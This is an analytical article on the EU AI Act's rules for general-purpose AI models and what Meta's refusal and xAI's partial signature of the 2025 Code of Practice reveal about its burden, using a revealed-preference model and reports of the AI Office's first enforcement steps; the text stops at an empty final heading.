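# What Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature reveal about the burden of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

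## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and the three chapters of the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Following the Code is an accepted way to show compliance with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and most other well-known Western developers signed it. Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama models, refused. xAI, Elon Musk's company that develops the Grok models, signed only one of the Code's three chapters.

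The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) binds Meta and xAI regardless of what they sign. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended it. Much of the Act concerns AI systems in particular uses, but the Code deals only with Chapter V, which concerns the models underneath those systems.

### Which models and which companies the rules cover

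The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release.

"A wide range" is open to interpretation, so the Commission added a numerical test in guidelines of July 2025. According to the European Commission's answers on those guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. The Commission says 10^23 of them is what developers typically use to train a model with one billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on a large dataset. There are exceptions, as a narrow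 model above the threshold may not count and a versatile one below it may. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model or has it developed and places it on the EU market under its own name. Neither the provider's home country nor the form of release matters, since the Commission counts downloads, cloud services, programming interfaces and models inside a company's own apps. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

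### What every provider owes under Article 53

In the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, current to 27 July 2026, every provider has four main duties.

The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. It must give this documentation on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such providers. It must also give separate documentation to companies that build the model into their own products, so that they can understand the model's abilities and limits and meet their own duties under the Act.

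The remaining two duties concern training data. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for finding and respecting rights reservations, the machine-readable statements that rightholders use to forbid mining their works for AI training. The provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office.

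The law specifies some duties in more detail than others. Two annexes to the Act list the minimum contents of the documentation, and the template sets the form of the training-content summary. The copyright duty has neither an annex nor a template. Article 53 requires providers to use "state-of-the-art technologies" to identify reservations of rights, but leaves the other details open. A code that fills in the details therefore has more to add on copyright than on documentation, at least judging by the legal text.

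Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and if they publish the weights (the learned parameters) along with information on the model's architecture and use. The Commission interprets this exemption narrowly and denies it to models that providers monetise. Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and a training-content summary.

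### The systemic-risk threshold and Article 55

The Act sets further duties for models "with systemic risk". Systemic risks arise from capabilities at the level of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm in the EU, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model can enter this class in two ways. It may have "high impact capabilities", judged by technical tools and benchmarks, or the Commission may designate it as equivalent to such a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Since capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes them in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. That threshold is a hundred times the one used as an indicator that a model is general-purpose.

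By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text thus needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold of 10^25. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the same text needs about 7 × 10^23, far below the threshold. In early 2025 the European Commission put the cost of training a model at the threshold in the tens of millions of euros and counted only "a handful of companies" that developed models with systemic risk. The Commission must adjust the threshold when the technology makes that necessary. The text of July 2026 still had 10^25.

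A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, the provider can challenge the presumption by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so the challenge does not delay them.

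There are four extra duties, which the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out in a few lines each:

- The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
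- It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible remedies.
- It must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure that holds it, against cyberattack.

The open-source exemption does not apply to these models. A company that lets anyone download the weights of a model above the threshold must provide the same documentation as a company that keeps its weights secret, and must also meet the Article 55 duties. This matters for Meta, which had made open weights the centre of its AI strategy with Llama.

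Article 55 is even less detailed than Article 53. It does not list risks, define a sufficient evaluation or set the level of risk at which a provider must hold a model back. The Act relies on a code of practice to supply these details.

### How the experts drafted the Code, and what its chapters cover

Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 and allowed the Commission to write binding common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 56*). Industry therefore had a reason to take part even if it disliked the exercise, because the likely alternative to a voluntary code was a compulsory text that the Commission alone would draft.

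In September 2024 the AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Euronews (2024) reported that about 1,000 people attended the first plenary online, and that three members of the European Parliament had asked how the Commission was choosing the chairs and whether the chairs could deliver an adequate text in so short a time. Drafts followed in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields. More than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and national governments took part and sent over 1,600 written submissions, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code. The final text came ten weeks after the legal deadline.

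It has three chapters, with separate authors for each. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the official page on the Code, matches them to the law:

| Chapter | Duties it answers | Providers concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Article 53: documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model | All |
| Copyright | Article 53: copyright policy | All |
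| Safety and security | Article 55: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Only those with systemic-risk models |

The transparency chapter consists largely of a form for recording the required facts about a model. The copyright chapter sets out practical measures for meeting the duty to have a copyright policy, including ways to handle rights reservations. The safety and security chapter describes how a provider should identify, measure and control systemic risks and secure the model itself.

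The table omits the training-content summary because the Commission's template governs it. Providers have the same duty to produce the summary whether or not they sign the Code. The Code is also separate from a second voluntary code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which falls under Article 50 of the Act.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company may withdraw its signature at any time, but it must obey the Act whether or not it signs. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor follows an official European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. A signer relies on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission promises it a lighter administrative load.

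The Commission maintains that the Code creates no obligations beyond the Act and adds no burden. Meta gave the opposite view as its reason for refusing to sign. The disagreement can't be settled from the legal texts. Formally, the Code cannot add to the law, since no company has to sign it. But where the Act has a single general phrase and the Code has a specific measure, a company that signs gives up other ways of complying with the Act, which might have been cheaper.

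### When the duties began, and when the Commission could enforce them

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, 23 days after the Code appeared, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In the consolidated law (*Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*), Article 113 applies Chapter V from the 2025 date but delays the article on fines, and Article 111 gives the extra time for older models. The amending law of July 2026 changed the timetable for other parts of the Act but not these dates.

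Meta and xAI therefore decided whether to sign the Code a year before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules, and they had two years to bring the models they had already released into compliance. But a provider that released a new model in October 2025, for example, had to comply fully at once, even though the Commission could not yet penalize it for failing to do so.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations of a model under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93, as Martino Lena (2026) summarises in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November it was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. Both companies had signed the whole Code, so signing does not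 prevent such questions.

### Who signed

The Commission confirmed the Code as an adequate tool on 1 August 2025 and named the first signatories the same day. *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 2025) lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha among them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also lists Anthropic and xAI and reports that Meta had declined to sign.

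The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 by 1 August. The same 21 were on the list in September. Eight of the April signatories were gone, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. The Commission did not explain the changes. Every large developer that had signed in full was still listed, so the decline is not evidence that major companies had come to find the Code too burdensome.

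xAI stands apart from the 21 in a note beneath the list. Because it signed only the safety and security chapter, the European Commission states, it "will have to demonstrate compliance" on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". Article 56 does foresee partial adherence, but of the reverse kind: a provider whose models pose no systemic risk may limit itself to the Article 53 part and skip the safety commitments. xAI took on the chapter written for the most advanced models and declined the two written for everyone.

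Meta is on none of the lists of signatories from August 2025 to September 2026. It has to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for all its duties under Article 53, and under Article 55 for any model with systemic risk.

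## What Meta and xAI decided, and what such a decision can show

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code appeared. xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July. Each announcement was a social media post of a few sentences.

### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that Meta had carefully reviewed the Code and would not sign it. In the text reproduced by the financial news site TipRanks, he objected that the Code introduces "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) highlighted the same two objections.

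Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty contradicts the Commission's claim that signing brings more certainty. He did not say what was uncertain, but some things were still unsettled that day. The member states and the Commission had not yet approved the Code, so a company could not be sure that its signature would have any effect. Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that the member states might approve it as early as 22 July, and that the Commission had published further guidance for companies only on the day of Kaplan's post. Both uncertainties ended within two weeks, and Meta did not change its mind. A more lasting uncertainty is in the Code itself. Under the text published by the European Commission, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so a company could carry out every measure and still, in principle, be in breach.

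Anyone can check Kaplan's other objection, about measures that go beyond the Act, by comparing each measure with the article behind it. In his post, he named no measure, article or chapter.

He then turned from the Code to the law, writing that businesses and policymakers across Europe had spoken out against "this regulation". He added that 44 of Europe's largest businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, had signed a letter asking the Commission to "Stop the Clock". The letter supports him less than he implied. In the text published by the EU AI Champions Initiative, the group of European companies behind the letter, the signatories ask for a two-year delay to the AI Act before key obligations take effect. They could not have been judging the finished Code, because they complained that it "has yet to be released".

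The published list of signatories includes the heads of Airbus, BNP Paribas and Siemens Energy (a separate company from Siemens), but nobody from Bosch, Siemens or SAP. The list in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* also omits all three. According to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*, the head of Siemens, Roland Busch, refused to sign because he thought the letter did not go far enough. The EU rules he objected to were the AI Act and EU data law. The heads of Mistral and of Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, signed the letter, and both companies then signed the Code in full. A company could therefore want the Act delayed and still accept the Code.

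Kaplan's last claim was a forecast that "over-reach" would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that build on them. This is a claim about the European economy, not directly about Meta's own costs.

Meta had taken almost the same position five months earlier, on a draft of the Code. Kroet (2025), in *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*, reported a live-streamed interview that Kaplan gave at a Meta event in Brussels on 4 February. He said that the draft went beyond the AI Act in ways that were "frankly, unworkable", and that Meta would not sign it as it stood. Agence Europe reported a more specific complaint from the same event, that the Code put "unnecessary hurdles" in the way of Western open-source models. That would have been a burden particular to companies like Meta, which had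 built its strategy on open weights, but Kaplan did not repeat the complaint in July. The experts revised the Code between the two statements, and Kaplan's words don't show whether the final text kept what Meta disliked or Meta's objection never depended much on the details.

The July post also lacks any estimate of cost and any account of how Meta would comply with the Act without the Code.

### xAI's partial signature

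xAI wrote on X that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the safety and security chapter. It went on to say, in the text that Reuters printed, that the AI Act and the Code "have a portion that promotes AI safety", but that "its other parts" contain requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It described the copyright provisions as "clearly" an over-reach.

"Its" could refer to the Act, the Code or both, but since xAI had just mentioned the two together, it was probably attacking the Act as well. The Act binds xAI whether or not it signs the Code, so only an objection to what the Code adds to Article 53 is a direct reason for leaving the copyright chapter unsigned.

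xAI was more specific than Meta in naming copyright, but it did not identify a copyright measure that went too far. It did not mention transparency by name at all, so the only reason it gave for leaving out that chapter is the general phrase about "other parts". The post did not even contain an explicit refusal. Reuters asked, outside business hours, whether xAI would sign the other two chapters and got no answer. The refusal became visible on the European Commission's list, where xAI still had only the one chapter in September 2026.

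Complaints of this kind do not settle much by themselves, because a company can easily criticise a rule whether or not it goes on to accept it. A day before xAI's post, Google announced that it would sign the Code. It too warned of slow approvals, demands to reveal trade secrets, and requirements that go beyond existing EU copyright law, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Despite their similar complaints about copyright, Google signed the copyright chapter and xAI did not.

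### Meta could have signed a single chapter

Meta's refusal can have a bearing on the separate chapters of the Code only because the Commission let companies choose among them before Meta announced its decision. On 17 July the Commission published a signature form alongside *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). That afternoon, *AI model providers told they can opt out* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had confirmed companies could pick which chapters to adopt. They would lose only the right to rely on the excluded parts as proof of compliance. The Commission's questions and answers on signing contain the same rule.

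MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) pointed out that Meta refused even after this clarification. But Bertuzzi's report appeared at 16:15 GMT on 17 July and MLex's at 12:20 GMT the next day, so Meta had quite possibly settled its answer earlier, in which case the post was a judgement on the Code as a whole. The timing could explain only the initial refusal, because the Commission set no deadline for signing. Meta could have signed a single chapter at any time afterwards, and by September 2026 it had not.

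So Meta turned down each of the three chapters, and xAI turned down two. What can an outsider conclude about the chapters' costs?

### A rule for the decision to sign

Economists often have to estimate costs and values that nobody will disclose. One method is revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. Economists look at what someone chose and what else was available, and infer what that person valued more. The method is appealing here because a choice with consequences is better evidence than a complaint, but a company may sign or refuse for reasons unrelated to the Code's burden.

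Four quantities are enough to describe the choice:

- C is the cost of complying with the AI Act by following the Code.
- L is the cost of complying by other means, which includes the work of explaining those means to the AI Office.
- B is the benefit of being a signatory, such as a lighter administrative load.
- S is the signalling value of signing, meaning what the company gains or loses because of what its signature tells other people. S is negative if somebody who matters to the company, such as the US government, rewards refusal.

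A company that signs ends up with B − C + S. A company that does not sign ends up with −L. It does better by signing if the first amount is larger than the second, which means that

B + L − C + S > 0.

The added cost of signing is C − L, so equivalently, a company signs if this added cost is less than B + S. Each consequence should be counted only once. For example, if L includes the extra questions a non-signer must answer, B can't also include a signer's benefit from avoiding them.

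The Commission cannot change the law through the Code, but it can make signing more attractive by raising B, or by demanding more of companies that comply in other ways. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* calls this "choice architecture", using incentives to steer companies towards compliance.

The decision depends only on the difference between C and L. If the EU added a duty to the Act that cost every provider 20, whether or not it had signed the Code, C and L would both rise by 20 and no company would have a reason to change its decision. A refusal to sign can therefore show at most that the Code is a worse way to comply with the Act than the alternatives, not that the Act itself is a heavy burden.

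This helps to sort the two companies' reasons. Kaplan in effect claimed that C is larger than L when he wrote that the Code's measures exceed the Act. His point about legal uncertainty could mean that B is small, or that C includes a legal risk. xAI's complaint about copyright also concerns C and L, if it was aimed at the Code. But the remark about Europe's "wrong path", the letter about delaying the Act and xAI's attack on the Act's other parts all concern burdens that fall on signers and non-signers alike. These complaints may be sincere, but they can be reasons for not signing only through S, as a form of protest.

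### The same costs can lead to opposite decisions

A hypothetical company has B = 15, L = 30 and C = 40, in any unit of money. If nobody else cares whether it signs, S = 0 and the sum is 15 + 30 − 40 + 0 = 5, so the company signs.

Now suppose that a government signals its dislike of foreign rules for AI, and the company expects to lose 10 in goodwill by signing. S is now −10, the sum is −5, and the company refuses, even though the added cost of signing is still 10.

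An outsider who sees this refusal and assumes that S is zero will conclude that the added cost is more than 15, enough to outweigh the benefit, when it is actually 10. The same assumption can also lead an outsider to underestimate the cost. A company that gains 10 in goodwill from signing would accept an added cost of up to 25, so it might sign even if the code were expensive. Neither Meta's refusal nor the signatures of Google and Microsoft can therefore prove by itself whether the Code is costly.

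S deserves serious consideration in Meta's case. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta would work with President Trump against countries trying to rein in social media platforms, as Kroet reported. Refusal is also a more convincing signal because it carries a risk. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that companies that did not sign "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny", according to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*. A company that accepts this risk gives Washington some evidence that its opposition is real, and Brussels some evidence that it is willing to hold out for better terms. But a refusal caused purely by high costs would look the same from outside.

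### Why a choice between chapters reveals more

The rule applies separately to each chapter, which has its own B, L, C and S. Continuing with invented numbers, we set B + L − C at 15 for the safety chapter and 5 for the copyright chapter. We assume that signing either chapter does the company the same political damage.

If the damage is zero, the company signs both chapters. If it is 10 per chapter, the safety chapter is still worth 5 but the copyright chapter is worth −5, so the company signs only the safety chapter. If the damage is 20, it signs neither. These three outcomes match the decisions of Google, xAI and Meta, respectively, even though the costs are the same in each case and only the political damage changes.

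The political damage affects how many chapters the company signs, but it never reverses their order. No single value of S for both chapters could lead this company to sign the copyright chapter and refuse the safety chapter. In algebra, S appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. A company that signs the safety chapter and declines the copyright chapter has therefore revealed that, for it,

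B + L − C is larger for safety than for copyright,

and an observer can learn this without knowing anything about S. The same goes for safety and transparency. xAI's choice does not reveal which of the two chapters it declined was the less attractive.

Meta's decision provides no such ranking. In the example, a company that refuses both chapters might face high costs in both, high costs in one with moderate political damage, or low costs in both with severe political damage. Even a company that would save money by following the Code would refuse to sign if S were low enough.

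The political damage from signalling might instead come from any appearance on the Commission's list, however many chapters the company signs. xAI's decision would then be even more informative. After signing the safety chapter, it would already have suffered the damage and could have added the copyright chapter without suffering more. If it still declined, B + L − C for copyright must have been below zero on its own. Meta's refusal would remain as hard to interpret as before, because it would show only that the value of any chapters it found worthwhile did not outweigh the damage.

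### Where the comparison fails

The ranking reflects the value of signing each chapter, not its cost. Suppose that following the safety chapter costs 100 and complying with Article 55 another way costs 110, and that the copyright figures are 40 and 20. With B at 15 for each and no signalling, signing the safety chapter is worth 25 and signing the copyright chapter is worth −5. The company therefore signs only the safety chapter, even though it costs two and a half times as much as the copyright chapter. Such a case is plausible, because Article 55 is so brief that a company working without the Code has to guess what kind of evaluation the AI Office will accept. xAI's signature is thus compatible with a very expensive safety chapter, as long as the alternative was at least about as expensive.

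S may also differ between chapters, in which case it no longer cancels out. Suppose both chapters have the original values of B = 15, L = 30 and C = 40, so that each is worth 5 before signalling. If signing the safety chapter gains the company 5 in reputation and signing the copyright chapter loses it 10 in political goodwill, the totals are 10 and −5. The company then signs only the safety chapter, as xAI did, although both chapters cost it the same. xAI began its post by declaring its support for AI safety, which suggests that it saw some reputational value in that chapter. The possibility that S varies is a serious weakness in the inference, and only evidence about who was watching, and what they wanted, can reduce it.

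A further problem is that a company expecting lax supervision may discount C, since it can sign and then carry out only part of what it promised. If C is really 50, with B = 15 and L = 30, the sum is −5 and the company should refuse. If it expects to get away with doing only four-fifths of the work, C falls to 40 and it signs. The European Commission's terms left some room for this reasoning. Its invitation of 17 July described a signature as a signal of intent to adhere, and its questions and answers allow signatories time to put all the measures into practice.

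Lax supervision can also make refusal more likely. If a company expects to bear only half of C and half of L, and the benefit of signing also halves, then B + L − C in the original example falls from 5 to 2.5. A company facing political damage of 3 would have signed before but now refuses. S matters more as the other quantities shrink. When Meta and xAI decided, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for another year, so their choices may be better evidence about politics than the same choices would be today.

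There is little direct evidence on whether signatories discounted their promises. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates how much developers disclose, comes closest. It compared eight signatories with developers that had not signed and found wide variation in both groups. Among the signatories, IBM scored high and xAI low. Among the non-signatories, AI21 Labs scored high and four companies scored low. The researchers concluded that the policy had "minimal impact" on transparency so far, because the Commission was not yet enforcing penalties and the Code had appeared midway through their work.

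That is weak evidence that companies treat a signature lightly. The index measures what companies tell the public, whereas the transparency chapter mostly concerns what they tell the AI Office and the businesses that use their models. The chapter only encourages companies to consider publishing the same information. The index also counts xAI as a signatory, but xAI never signed the transparency chapter, so its low score can't be an example of a broken transparency commitment under the Code.

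### What the explanations imply about other choices

Economists who estimate rules like this one normally use many choices, because any single choice depends partly on things they cannot observe. Here we have only one refusal and one partial signature, so we also need to look at what the same companies, and others in a similar position, did when the costs or the audience were different.

Some of Meta's later choices distinguish fairly well between the explanations for its refusal. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House urged Meta to submit its models to a voluntary review that OpenAI, Google and others had already joined. Meta should resist such a request from any government if it finds safety testing burdensome, but agree if it refused the Code to please Washington. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*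 (De Biase, 2026) reports that Meta accepted the EU's content-marking code in August 2026. That request came from Brussels, as the Code did, but it concerned the labelling of AI output rather than the training data at issue in the copyright chapter.

The accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026) is a weaker test because it is only "morally binding", so even a company with high safety costs could sign it at little expense. All these comparisons assume that the companies' circumstances had not changed much since July 2025, which is doubtful for S in particular.

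More than one explanation may be true at once. A choice is most useful where two of them lead to opposite expectations.

| Explanation for not signing | What to expect elsewhere if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright cost | The company accepts codes that do not restrict training data, and resists those that do | It also refuses chapters or codes with no copyright terms |
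| Disclosure cost | It reveals little about its models in any country, and scores low in transparency ratings | It publishes the same facts voluntarily |
| Safety cost | It avoids outside testing in the US as well as the EU | It signs the safety chapter, or submits its models for review elsewhere |
| US politics | It accepts requests from Washington and refuses similar ones from Brussels; other US developers also refuse the Code | It signs another EU code while Washington remains hostile to EU rules |
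| Bargaining with Brussels | It makes specific demands, and signs once the Commission meets them | It makes no demands, or still refuses after a concession |

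## What a signature was worth to a company

Politics aside, a refusal to sign is evidence of a heavy burden only if the company gave up something valuable by refusing, and in July 2025 a signature was worth little.

### What the Commission offered

The Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that it would focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they were following the Code. A signatory would therefore know in advance what the AI Office wanted to see, and could answer many questions with documents it had already written. This advantage is temporary because Article 53 lets providers rely on a code only until an official European standard covers the same duties.

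The Commission also offered help and patience at the start. In a July 2025 text carried by the news site EUbusiness, it said the AI Office would work closely with providers in the first year, "in particular" those who adhered to the Code. According to the Commission's questions and answers, the AI Office would treat a signatory that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith and would not reproach it for breaking the Act.

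Signing could also reduce a fine. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Meta's turnover in 2024 was about $164.5 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $4.9 billion.

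Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments made under a code of practice into account when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi reported in August 2025 that signatories could expect smaller fines and less scrutiny, but neither the Act nor the guidelines put a figure on the discount. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a structured dialogue that usually takes place before the Commission orders a company to take corrective measures. The company can offer its own commitments during this dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. Article 101 treats these commitments the same way as those made under a code. A company that refused the Code in 2025 could therefore still earn some credit towards a smaller fine after the Commission had started asking questions, at least where systemic risks were at issue.

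Signatories can also join a taskforce that discusses with the AI Office how to apply the Code. A seat is most useful where the Code is vague, because members hear early how officials interpret it and can try to influence them. This could matter a good deal for the safety chapter, since methods for testing advanced models are still developing, but much less for a form with fixed boxes. Meta could probably get meetings in Brussels without a seat, so the taskforce would have been worth more to a small company.

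The guidelines also mention greater trust from people outside the Commission as an advantage of signing. Microsoft and Google sell AI services to European businesses, many of which want evidence that their suppliers obey the law. Meta gave its Llama models away and earned nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it had fewer such customers to reassure. Signing may therefore have been worth less to Meta than to Microsoft, even if the Code's measures would have cost both companies the same.

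### What the Commission warned non-signatories of

A company that does not sign has to tell the AI Office what it does instead. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis that compares the company's own measures with those in the Code, so a company that rejects the Code may still have to go through it measure by measure.

The Commission's guidelines also warn that a company that has not signed may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company complies. This warning largely restates the promise of lighter supervision for signatories, so it adds little to the value of a signature.

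### Why this was worth little in July 2025

When Meta and xAI made their decisions, the Commission could not fine anyone or compel answers for another year. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said requests for information and access to models would become mandatory only in August 2026. A company that did not sign the Code might get more requests from the AI Office, but for a year it could ignore them without risking a fine.

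The discount on fines had little value for the same reason. For a hypothetical company that expects a 5% chance of a €500 million fine in a given year, and expects its Code commitments to reduce the fine by a tenth, the discount is worth 0.05 × €500 million × 0.1, or €2.5 million a year. Until August 2026 the discount was worth nothing, because the chance of a fine was zero.

Companies also had grounds to doubt how closely the AI Office could supervise them even after that date, which weakened the threat of extra scrutiny. Agence Europe reported, some months before the powers took effect, that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.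 These figures came after Meta and xAI had decided, but the office is unlikely to have been much larger in July 2025.

The extra time for older models also helped, because it covered most of what the two companies were then offering. Meta had released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 3.3 that December. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold for systemic risk. xAI had released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 on 9 July, the day before the Code appeared. Any of these models that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply.

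Llama 4 is a harder case. Both versions released in April 2025 could process images as well as text, and Meta's terms withheld such multimodal models from companies based in the EU and people living there. Europeans could still use products that contained them. Whether Llama 4 got the extra time therefore depends on whether Meta had built it into its own European products by the deadline.

New models got no extra time, and both companies were certain to release some. But the guidelines treat anything a provider does to a model after its large initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that kept refining an old model could therefore argue that the updated versions also had until 2027 to comply.

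Since there was no deadline for signing, a company could also refuse in July 2025, stay outside for a year without fines, and sign the day before they became possible. It would lose only the AI Office's help, a year on the taskforce and perhaps some goodwill. Meta's continued absence from the list in September 2026, when both fines and compulsory requests were possible, is therefore better evidence that signing was burdensome than its original announcement. Politics could also explain the later choice.

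### The first requests for information

The Commission began to use its new powers three weeks after receiving them. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of AI models. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests.

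Virkkunen explained the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to tell the Commission how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

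Virkkunen said the copyright questions went to developers that had not published a training-content summary or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. The Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier also described two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. According to an Agence Europe report that Cornelißen cites, the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

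Signing the Code is not one of these criteria. Every provider must publish the training-content summary, and any provider can answer a letter. By Virkkunen's account, a company that had done both would have avoided the copyright questions even if it had refused the Code, and a signatory that had done neither would have received them.

The Commission has not published the names of the recipients, so a direct comparison of the two groups is impossible. When Euractiv asked Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, none replied immediately. In August 2026 there were 21 full signatories, or 22 companies with xAI. Even if all 22 had received a request, at least nine of the more than 30 recipients must have signed nothing. The true number is probably higher, since some signatories were surely among the providers in close dialogue. But many more developers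 are outside the Code than inside it, so this does not prove that the AI Office singled out non-signatories.

Signing may have helped indirectly, because the AI Office had promised signatories in particular its close cooperation in the first year, and companies that cooperated closely were less likely to receive a formal request. In its answers on the start of enforcement, the European Commission calls dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough, but it does not limit these dialogues to signatories. Mätzler recalls that before August 2026 the AI Office was very cooperative towards the providers his firm represents, and he does not distinguish between signatories and non-signatories. If a company could get most of the benefit by answering the AI Office's questions, signing added little.

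The Commission can fine a company that gives a false, incomplete or misleading reply to a request, even if it finds no other breach. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that refusing to answer is itself grounds for a fine, although according to Euractiv the Commission would first send a second request. A signatory that had kept its Code documents in order would have had much of the answer ready.

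Mätzler also infers from the requests that the AI Office expects a provider to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". This is stricter than the Act, which requires a non-signatory to show compliance with the Act's own articles. If officials measure everyone against the Code, a company that doesn't sign can save money only by finding a cheaper way to the same results, which it must also explain to the AI Office. Signing would then add little cost for most companies. Meta and xAI may have expected more freedom than this in July 2025.

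### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

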